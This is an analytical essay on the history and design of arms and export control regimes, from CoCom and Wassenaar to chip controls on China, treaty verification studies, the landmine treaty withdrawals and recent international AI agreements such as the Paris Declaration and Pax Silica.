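The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to stop the Soviet bloc from getting militarily useful technology. Of three later groups, one covers nuclear technology, one covers missiles, and one covers conventional arms and other dual-use goods.

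| Group | Purpose | Members | Voting rule | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Deny strategic technology to communist countries | 17 at the end, all American allies | Unanimity, including for exceptions to the embargo | None of its own, but the United States punished violators |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | Keep nuclear exports from helping bomb programmes | 48, including Russia and China | Consensus | None automatic, but members may agree to stop supplying a violator |
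| Missile Technology Control Regime, since 1987 | Limit the spread of missiles and drones that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | 35, including Russia but not China | Consensus | None of its own, but American law penalises some sellers |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | Make exports of arms and dual-use goods more open and prevent destabilising build-ups | 42, including Russia but not China | Consensus | None, and no procedure for expelling a member |

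CoCom's members faced a common enemy and relied on American protection. A 1951 American law also threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Even so, governments had trouble controlling their companies. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false export papers to help supply the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. After the sale became public in 1987, the US Congress barred the companies involved from the American market for three years, and Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports.

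When the Cold War ended, CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor and also decided to help Russia gain access to high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Russia then became a founding member of the new group. CoCom required unanimity, as Wassenaar does, but for different decisions. A CoCom member needed the others' consent to sell an embargoed item, so any member could block the sale. Wassenaar governments decide on their own sales and vote on what the control lists should contain, so any member can block a proposed control.

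### The missile group: membership as a reward

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime place their strictest export controls on missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. These controls, along with American pressure, helped end the Condor II, a missile Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi backing. But North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles to Iran, Syria and others. It needed the money and had little reason to fear these buyers.

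Joining the group can bring political and commercial benefits, which the United States has used as side payments. In 1979 South Korea promised to keep the range of its missiles under 180 kilometres in return for American technology, but by the late 1990s it wanted longer-range missiles to match North Korea's. In January 2001 the United States agreed to raise the limit to 300 kilometres as part of a deal for South Korea to join the group, which is meant to restrict missiles. South Korea joined in March.

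Ukraine had inherited one of the Soviet Union's main missile factories and wanted to sell space launches to Western customers. In March 1998 it agreed not to supply turbines for a reactor that Russia was building in Iran. In return, the United States offered nuclear cooperation and supported Ukraine's entry into the missile group, which it joined later that year. These rewards won real concessions, but a state can join only once, so entry can't be offered to it again in exchange for further concessions.

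### The exemption for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if it accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. India refused to open its weapons programme to inspectors, so it could buy very little.

In 2005 President George W. Bush promised to change this, mainly because the United States wanted India as a counterweight to China. France and Russia wanted to sell reactors. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and place 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to resist. They gave way on 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying and a renewed Indian promise not to test nuclear weapons, and the group exempted India from its rule.

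Supporters said the exemption brought more Indian reactors under inspection. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. Both were right, but the exemption also gave a country that had never joined the NPT much of the trade that other countries had obtained by giving up nuclear weapons. Even Canada, whose reactor had supplied the plutonium for the 1974 test, agreed in 2015 to sell India uranium. China meanwhile built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an agreement made before it joined the group covered them.

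The vote also shows that some states can use a veto more easily than others. Ireland could have blocked the exemption alone, but only by defying the United States, France and Russia over a country that posed no direct threat to it. China has found it much easier to block the full membership in the group that India has sought since 2016.

### Russia's veto in Wassenaar

Russia has used the consensus rule in Wassenaar to block several additions to the control lists. Western countries have restricted exports to Russia since its invasion of Ukraine, so Russia has little reason to help them coordinate. It has also blocked new members. Montenegro met all the conditions but could not get in, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). Wasil and colleagues note that some experts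 think Russia stays mainly to gather intelligence about the other members.

The group still works on less contentious subjects. In 2025 its members updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes and removed some temperature sensors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states and the European Union have responded to the vetoes by adopting the blocked controls themselves. The EU's September 2026 list added advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in chipmaking (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). American and European officials have also discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia.

 

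That idea appears in an analysis summarised by WorldECR (2024). A smaller group would agree more easily, but its members would lose the information on Russian exports that they still get through Wassenaar. If countries copy controls individually, a company in a country without them can still make the sale.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict chip machines

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It had consulted its allies but acted alone, which CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls "a major diplomatic gamble". The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Japanese companies make many of the other chipmaking tools. If these suppliers had replaced the American ones, JD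 Supra suggests, China might have recovered within a couple of years instead of a decade.

The Dutch and Japanese governments also feared that foreign competitors would replace their companies in China, an analyst told The New York Times (*Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*). A joint deal with the United States reduced that fear, because the three countries had most of the companies that could make those sales instead. American toolmakers had already given up sales.

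The United States also lobbied both governments for months, and President Biden met both prime ministers in January 2023. It could also threaten to restrict ASML's sales itself, since it claims the right to control foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The three governments reached a deal on 27 January but kept the details private, according to The Diplomat's *The Current State of U.S.-China Chip Competition* (2023).

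The Dutch government announced its controls in March in a letter that named neither China nor the United States. It had already stopped EUV sales to China, and the new rules required licences for the most advanced of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Japan's controls followed in July. When the United States extended its claim of jurisdiction over foreign-made machines in December 2024, it exempted both countries, which rewarded them for having their own controls.

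The controls have so far cost the companies less than their governments might have feared. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 16% in 2021 to 33% in 2025, according to AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV*, because Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of the machines that were still legal. ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20% this year, but demand for AI chips elsewhere has more than made up for the drop. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. ASML would have sold more without the controls, but the Netherlands gave up much less than it would have under a ban on all advanced machines.

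### The dispute over the MATCH Act

American lawmakers now want the allies to give up more. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they did not, the United States would itself restrict their companies' equipment. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the Netherlands and Japan still allow such servicing. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, argues that without servicing, Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete within a few years.

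The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. He was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the US bill, and was considering countermeasures if it passed, according to a Reuters report cited in Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

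Europe has resisted this kind of pressure before. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. Their governments, including Margaret Thatcher's in Britain, told them to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions after about five months. The Dutch position is weaker if ASML cannot do without American parts, but American chip companies also depend on ASML's machines.

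The United States has also been inconsistent about its own sales. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia sold China slightly slower chips, which the Commerce Department considered nearly as good for training AI, until new rules covered them in October 2023. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its more powerful H200 chip if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Allies may reasonably ask why their companies should give up sales that an American company is allowed to make.

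Congress may soon restrict both. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the MATCH Act and a measure to block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. Congress was expected to pass the package within days. Enforcement would remain a problem. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China.

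### Does exclusion create new suppliers?

Critics of export controls argue that a country cut off from a technology will learn to make it, and the suppliers will then lose both sales and leverage. India's rocket programme supports this argument. In 1991 a Russian agency agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn very cold liquid fuel, and the technology to make them. The United States said the deal broke the missile group's rules and imposed sanctions. In 1993 Russia kept the sale of engines but dropped the technology transfer. India then developed its own engine and first flew it successfully in January 2014.

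The controls therefore delayed India by up to twenty years but did not stop it. The delay did little for anyone's security, because such engines take too long to fuel to be much use in missiles. The Soviet Union, by contrast, remained years behind in computing under the CoCom embargo, even though it copied IBM's computers from the late 1960s and built a large industry. Central planning was probably as much to blame as the embargo, so the case shows only that a determined country can fail to catch up.

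China was trying to make its own chips well before the 2022 controls; its "Made in China 2025" plan dates from 2015. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to buy from local toolmakers whose products they had previously avoided. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. The factory had used older foreign machines and printed some layers in several passes, so the chip was better evidence of gaps in the controls than of Chinese self-sufficiency.

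Making the machines is harder. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* says China does not yet produce the key tools at scale, though the foundation supports tighter controls and has an interest in saying so. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that worked but had not yet made usable chips.

Suppose China would take fifteen years to build its own machines if it could buy foreign ones, and ten if it could not. Controls would then deny it the machines for ten years but end its dependence on foreign suppliers five years sooner. That could be worthwhile if the next ten years matter most, as many supporters of the controls believe about AI. But suppliers who later wanted to offer China access to their machines in return for limits on AI would be worse off, because China would no longer need to buy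 them.

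## What the treaties have in common and where they differ

A state's reasons for joining an arms agreement depend on how many other states have to hold back for it to work. Two rivals can rely on each other's restraint, but the backers of a treaty that needs a hundred members have to offer some other benefit or put states that stay out at a disadvantage.

| Agreement | Who could do harm alone | What joining cost | Main inducement | How others checked | Who stayed out | Who cheated |
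|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The United States, and soon the Soviet Union | American bombs, or the Soviet chance to build any | Avoiding an arms race | International ownership and inspection | Soviet Union | Nobody, as it never began |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Any large navy | Ships and, for Japan, equal rank | Savings, rivals' restraint | Own intelligence | None of the five powers | Japan and Italy, on cruisers |
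| SALT I to New START | Either superpower | A capped arsenal | The rival's restraint | Satellites, later inspections | China | Russia, which withheld data from 2023 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any state able to build a bomb | The option of a bomb | Protection, reactor supplies | IAEA safeguards | India, Israel, Pakistan | Iraq, Libya, North Korea and, according to the IAEA's board, Iran |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any state with skilled biologists | Little for most states | Few demands | No inspections | Israel; Egypt and Syria have not ratified | Soviet Union, South Africa |
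| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any state with a chemical industry | Stockpiles, access for inspectors | Trade penalties, help with costs | Inspections | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | Syria |
| Export control groups | Any main supplier | Lost sales | Other suppliers' restraint, American rewards | Members' reports and intelligence | China, from all but the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Japanese and Norwegian companies under CoCom |
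| Test-ban treaty | Any nuclear-armed state | The option of testing | Others' restraint | A worldwide network of sensors | Nine of the 44 required states | Nobody, as it is not in force |
| Landmine ban | Any army | A cheap defensive weapon | The norm against a weapon that mostly hurts civilians | Members' own reports | United States, Russia, China | Ukraine |

Some states stay out of several treaties. Israel has not fully joined the nuclear, biological, chemical, test-ban or landmine treaty, and Egypt has fully joined only the nuclear one. The terms of these treaties differ too much to be the main reason. Egypt stays out of the others largely because of Israel, and Israel stays out largely because of its neighbours, so better terms on inspections or trade would do little to change their minds.

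The states that cheated had joined their treaties in different ways. Syria joined under threat of attack and North Korea at Soviet urging, while the Soviet Union helped write the treaty it broke. After they were exposed, other governments did less than they might have, because Syria had a powerful protector, North Korea could retaliate, and the Soviet Union was a superpower. Libya had none of these advantages and gave up its programme.

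Military usefulness also helps explain which weapons states give up. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive than chemical ones, yet the nuclear powers have kept them while nearly every state has renounced gas. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to military value and conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. This supports the view that treaties mostly record what states already wanted. But usefulness depends on the user, and Syria's government went on using gas after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention because its opponents had little protection.

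### Which technologies states can inspect

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied how the technology itself affects the chances of an agreement. They examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them, from firearms to cyber weapons, and scored each as high or low on two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions are developed similarly, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast a civilian version could be converted to military use. When distinguishability is low, states need more intrusive monitoring to detect cheating. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, which depends partly on how cheap it is. When integration is high, inspectors are likely to see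 secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

Some technologies changed category over time, so the 24 technologies produced 29 episodes.

| Category | Episodes | Examples | Main obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | None serious | Agreements on both |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Catching cheats | Agreements on three, with inspections or narrow bans |
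| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Protecting other secrets | Many agreements, with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 | Both | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. An American official pointed out in 1967 that spies could often locate a nuclear plant, but usually only inspectors could tell what went on inside. But inspectors at such a plant learn little about the host's tanks, aircraft or troops. West German officials saw an advantage in inspections, because the Soviet government would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

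Anti-satellite weapons posed the same detection problem, but the technology was not isolated from other military uses. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. In talks that began in 1978, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but they could also have exposed details of the satellites that both countries' armed forces had come to rely on for navigation, surveillance and targeting. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that revealing information about these satellites could "create an unacceptable risk".

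The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. Hostility can't be the whole explanation, because the two governments agreed to intrusive inspections of missiles during the last round. In 1967, when satellites had fewer uses, they had banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, because American intelligence was confident of spotting a violation. But concerns about verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons may also have been a convenient objection, because such a ban could have interfered with the missile defences that the Reagan administration wanted to develop in space.

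By contrast, the superpowers failed to limit missiles in 1964 but succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credited better satellites for the success, while Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to changes in the rockets. In 1962 American analysts reported that the Soviet space and military programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the military missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States in number of missiles, which is a third plausible cause of the success.

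The scores behind these categories involve judgement. Vaynman and Volpe used a codebook, but when a technology's features suggested different scores, they had to decide which features mattered most. They almost certainly knew how the negotiations had ended, which may have influenced close calls. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because it has no verification. In that category, it seems that only a treaty that worked well would have counted against the theory.

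The easiest and hardest categories are also small, with seven episodes between them, three of which produced an agreement. Even if the category made no difference, there would be a one-in-seven chance that both of the easiest technologies were among those three. The 16 episodes in the largest category are better evidence, although in three of them the victors of a war imposed the limits on the losers.

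Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting observable behaviour instead of possession for technologies in the hardest category, where they expect AI to fall. The 1925 Geneva Protocol took this approach by banning the use of gas and germs in war but not their manufacture. The disadvantage is that nobody can respond to a violation until the damage is done.

### Does stricter verification put states off?

If governments fear inspections, treaties that require them should have more signatories that never ratify. Two teams studied questions like this at a two-day workshop in April 2026, using a database of 128 arms control agreements kept by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre.

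In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues measured each agreement's ratification gap, the share of its signatories that had not ratified it. They found no statistically significant link between this gap and how many verification mechanisms the agreement had, whether it had procedures for handling disputes, or whether it had two parties or many. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

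This result is weak evidence that inspections don't deter states from joining, because the ratification gap leaves out states that refuse to sign. Suppose 100 states sign a treaty without inspections and 90 of them ratify it. With inspections, only 60 would sign and 54 would ratify. The gap is 10% in both cases, even though the treaty has 36 fewer members with inspections.

Negotiators also tend to remove provisions that important governments will not accept. The 2001 protocol on biological inspections never opened for signature because the United States rejected it, so it has no ratification gap to measure. The treaties that reach signature are therefore those with inspections that states found tolerable.

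The measurements are also rough. Counting a treaty's verification mechanisms does not show how intrusive they are. The database gives the 2015 Iran deal a gap of 100%, although its negotiators made it a political agreement partly to avoid ratification by the US Senate. It also lists 33 states that have signed but not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, while a note to the article puts the current number at 25. With data this rough, the team's failure to find a significant link does not show that none exists.

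In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight, not even a procedure for raising concerns. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues regard the missing oversight as a fragile political choice. That is probably true of some agreements, but the five powers that signed the 1922 naval treaty did without inspectors because they could count one another's battleships.

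### Politics at home and the nuclear test ban

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains more of the ratification gap than treaty design does. They base this on earlier research and individual cases, since their own data don't cover it. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, the highest bar in any democracy. In China, which has no such legislative obstacle, the foreign ministry, the armed forces and other agencies bargain among themselves. Delay is risky everywhere because a new government may not want a treaty its predecessor signed. The United States, for example, signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, but President Trump renounced the signature in 2019.

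The US Senate's votes on two treaties show how much domestic support matters. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention but rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two and a half years later, in October 1999. Clinton was president and Republicans had a Senate majority for both votes. The test ban lost by 51 to 48, leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 it needed.

The United States intended to keep its nuclear weapons, unlike its chemical ones, and opponents of the test ban argued that it might need to test them to be sure they worked. The chemical treaty's trade penalties had also given the chemical industry a reason to lobby for ratification, whereas no industry would suffer if the test ban failed. Treaty design therefore affects domestic politics, which analysts will miss if they treat the two as rival explanations.

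The test ban takes effect only after 44 specific states ratify it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear reactors, so they include every country that could build a bomb then or might have been able to soon after. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine whose ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in August 2026, but its ratification was not one of the nine still needed.

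In the earlier example based on Barrett's model, a minimum participation clause works because a state that blocks the treaty loses the benefit of everyone else's restraint. The states blocking the test ban have lost very little, because nearly everyone has stopped testing anyway. Only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear test explosion since 1998. A state that refuses to ratify therefore gets most of the treaty's benefits and keeps the right to test.

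The list also lets rivals wait for each other. Pakistan has long tied its decision to India's, and Russia said it revoked its ratification to match the American position. India objected to the clause from the start because it did not intend to join and did not want the blame for holding up everyone else.

Because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect, its inspectors can't visit suspected test sites to check Trump's accusation that Russia and China have conducted nuclear tests, which both deny. The treaty's sensors already operate and can detect all but very small explosions.

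### What penalties add

A treaty may take effect and still change nothing. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of 224 statistical studies of treaties between more than two countries. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the results for policymakers. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended, and the review found no measurable benefit from treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems or the sea.

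Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, had better results than those without. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. These findings fit what happened in North Korea and Syria, where inspectors found evidence of cheating but other states could not agree on an effective response. They also support Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that demanding treaties need penalties.

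However, the link might exist because states accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. Those treaties would have good records even if nobody ever imposed a penalty. Poirier and Hoffman also note that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough to show whether they work. An average across many treaties can hide one that works, as Fuhrmann and Lupu's much more favourable estimate for the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests.

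The review excluded treaties between two countries, such as SALT I and New START. Those treaties depend on reciprocity, and a government cannot respond to cheating it has not noticed, so oversight matters a great deal. The review's finding that oversight made no difference is therefore a poor guide to agreements between two great powers.

Treaties also seemed to have less effect the more countries negotiated them, possibly because consensus among many governments produces weaker terms. The effects were larger when researchers measured them from signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty can itself influence governments. Another possibility is that governments often sign after they have decided to change, as the United States did with biological weapons.

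### Leaving the landmine ban

Penalties for breaking a treaty do not apply to a state that leaves it lawfully. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) left the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

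The test ban gave the most important states a veto over its entry into force, and it has never taken effect. Negotiators designed the landmine ban in almost the opposite way. Talks at the United Nations had stalled because every state had to agree, so Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty without the others. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 states and took effect in March 1999, only 15 months after 122 countries signed it, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

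This seemed a modest risk to Russia's neighbours when they joined between 2003 and 2012. The treaty's terms were the same when they gave notice of withdrawal in the summer of 2025, but the danger had grown. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) reports that all five linked their decision to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Both sides in that war have used mines, which slow an attacking army and steer it towards the defender's guns.

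Suppose belonging to the treaty is worth 2 units a year to a state, in reputation and civilian safety, and having mines would reduce its losses in an invasion by 40 units. The state should stay in only while it estimates the chance of invasion at less than 5% a year.

The invasion of Ukraine alone can't explain the timing of the withdrawals, because the five states stayed in the treaty for three years after it began. According to the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, the first announcements in March 2025 followed American suggestions that the United States might attach conditions to its defence of NATO allies. An American guarantee had helped West Germany accept not having nuclear weapons, and doubts about the guarantee may have encouraged the five to leave the landmine treaty. Norway also borders Russia and relies on NATO, but it stayed in the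 treaty, so the threat from Russia did not lead every government to withdraw.

The treaty's withdrawal rules gave the five a reason to leave before any war began. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it stays bound until the war ends. This rule already applied to Ukraine, which announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Delval and Rogers argue that Russia's other neighbours left while they still lawfully could.

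The ban's simplicity may have had a similar effect. Lamberth and Scharre argue that complete bans hold up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, because everyone can recognise a violation. Germany and Britain, for example, at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, but their restraint collapsed after German aircraft hit central London by mistake. A complete ban also leaves a worried government fewer choices. The Baltic states plan to lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting starts, but the treaty forbids even storing them, so they had to leave the treaty to prepare.

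The remaining members expressed "regret" and imposed no penalty. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this response was too weak. The treaty had nevertheless led members to destroy mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites a count of more than 55 million destroyed by 94 countries. Finland destroyed about a million after it joined, and it now plans to start making mines again, as do Lithuania and Poland.

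## Which states have joined AI agreements so far

The main international agreements on AI are less than four years old, so they have almost no record of compliance. The list of signatories is still some evidence of what governments will accept.

| Agreement | Who signed | Who is missing | Main duties | Benefits | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The EU, Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and others | China, Russia, India | Governments' use of AI must respect human rights | Shared legal standards | Members' own reports |
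| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China, Russia, Brazil and 26 others | The United States and nearly all Western countries | General cooperation | Promised help for poorer countries | None announced |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | The United States, China | Shared testing, incident reports, ways to shut models down | Early warning, comparable test results | Outside evaluation "as appropriate" |
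| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The United States and nine partners | China, Canada | Protecting AI technology and infrastructure | Cooperation, possible investment | None |
| US–China understandings, 2024–2026 | Both governments | Everyone else | Human control of nuclear use, talks on AI risks | Less chance of misreading each other | None |

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. States that join must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks, let people challenge decisions that harm them, and consider whether to ban particular uses.

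The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed within seven months. China took no part in the negotiations, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022.

The convention's exemptions cover most of what an arms control treaty would have to limit. The convention excludes national defence entirely, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, so a company could train a dangerous model without coming under the treaty. Each government chooses whether to apply the rules directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way. American negotiators had wanted the convention to exclude companies unless a state decided to include them.

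The convention requires each member to report on its own compliance within two years of joining and at intervals after that, but it has no inspectors or penalties. It takes effect after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, but no signatory ratified it in the first year. Slow parliamentary approval could explain much of that delay.

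The signatures are weak evidence that states will accept limits. The EU had adopted stricter rules, the AI Act, before it signed, so it had little left to give up. President Biden's government signed for the United States four months before President Trump took office, and Trump's officials have since rejected international control of AI.

### Who signed at the summits

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, warning that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China both signed, but they committed to little beyond further talks.

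China attended the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration in Paris, but the United States and Britain declined to. Britain said the declaration did too little on national security, and in his speech at the summit US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. A year later the United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit. None of these texts was binding, so governments could sign or refuse as the wording or their leaders changed. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to an agreement that required them to give something up.

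A second Paris text, signed on 9 November 2026, is more specific. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral. Neither Google nor any Chinese company signed.

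The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to build in ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This comes closer to a limit on frontier AI (the most capable general systems of the day) than anything in the binding European convention. But the companies accept outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for sharing news of serious incidents would help.

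The governments that signed have little frontier AI to restrain. The best models come from the United States and China. The American government could hold OpenAI and Anthropic to their promises, but it is not a signatory.

### The American-led accord on supply chains

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that want more secure supplies of the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs. ITIF's *Pax Silica timeline* (2026) records seven founding signatories and 25 by August 2026. The founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

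Some members went further on 15 November and signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the State Department's announcement names ten signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Another early report, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), counted nine, citing the *Financial Times*.

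The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The technologies include software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage, and the infrastructure includes ports, power grids and communications. Each government is supposed to enforce its own protective policies more strictly, and five working groups would coordinate the effort.

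The declaration is looser than the export control groups that came before it. It has no common control list and no binding limits on exports to China, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). CoCom and Wassenaar both had lists. Any restraint that follows would limit what members sell or reveal to outsiders, but leave them free to build whatever AI they liked. As of June, 35 countries had signed a separate Pax Silica statement that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

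The money on offer is modest. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, an average of about $10 million for each of the other 24 members. A large AI data centre costs billions. The department also proposed up to $50 million for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify shipments and speed approved cargo through customs. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract. The system would check cargo, but the declaration does not provide for checking the members themselves.

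Access to American technology is probably worth more to members than the fund. But the United Arab Emirates reached an outline deal for large numbers of American AI chips in May 2025, seven months before Pax Silica existed, so membership can't have been a condition of the original deal. Still, a country that depends on American export licences has reason to join what the United States asks it to join.

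The EU joined Pax Silica in June, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) promised new opportunities for European business. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that cites Euronews, reports that France described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Commission replied that the declaration is not legally binding. That probably made it easier to sign, but it also means that the EU's signature doesn't settle how far its members will follow American policy. No EU country was among the ten in San Francisco, although the *Financial Times* expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign within days.

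The United States also chooses its partners. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the United States favours allies that control bottlenecks in the supply chain. Japan and South Korea fit this pattern well, but Canada, a longtime US ally with large mineral reserves, was still outside the group after the June summit. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists the absence of Canada and Mexico among critics' complaints about the initiative.

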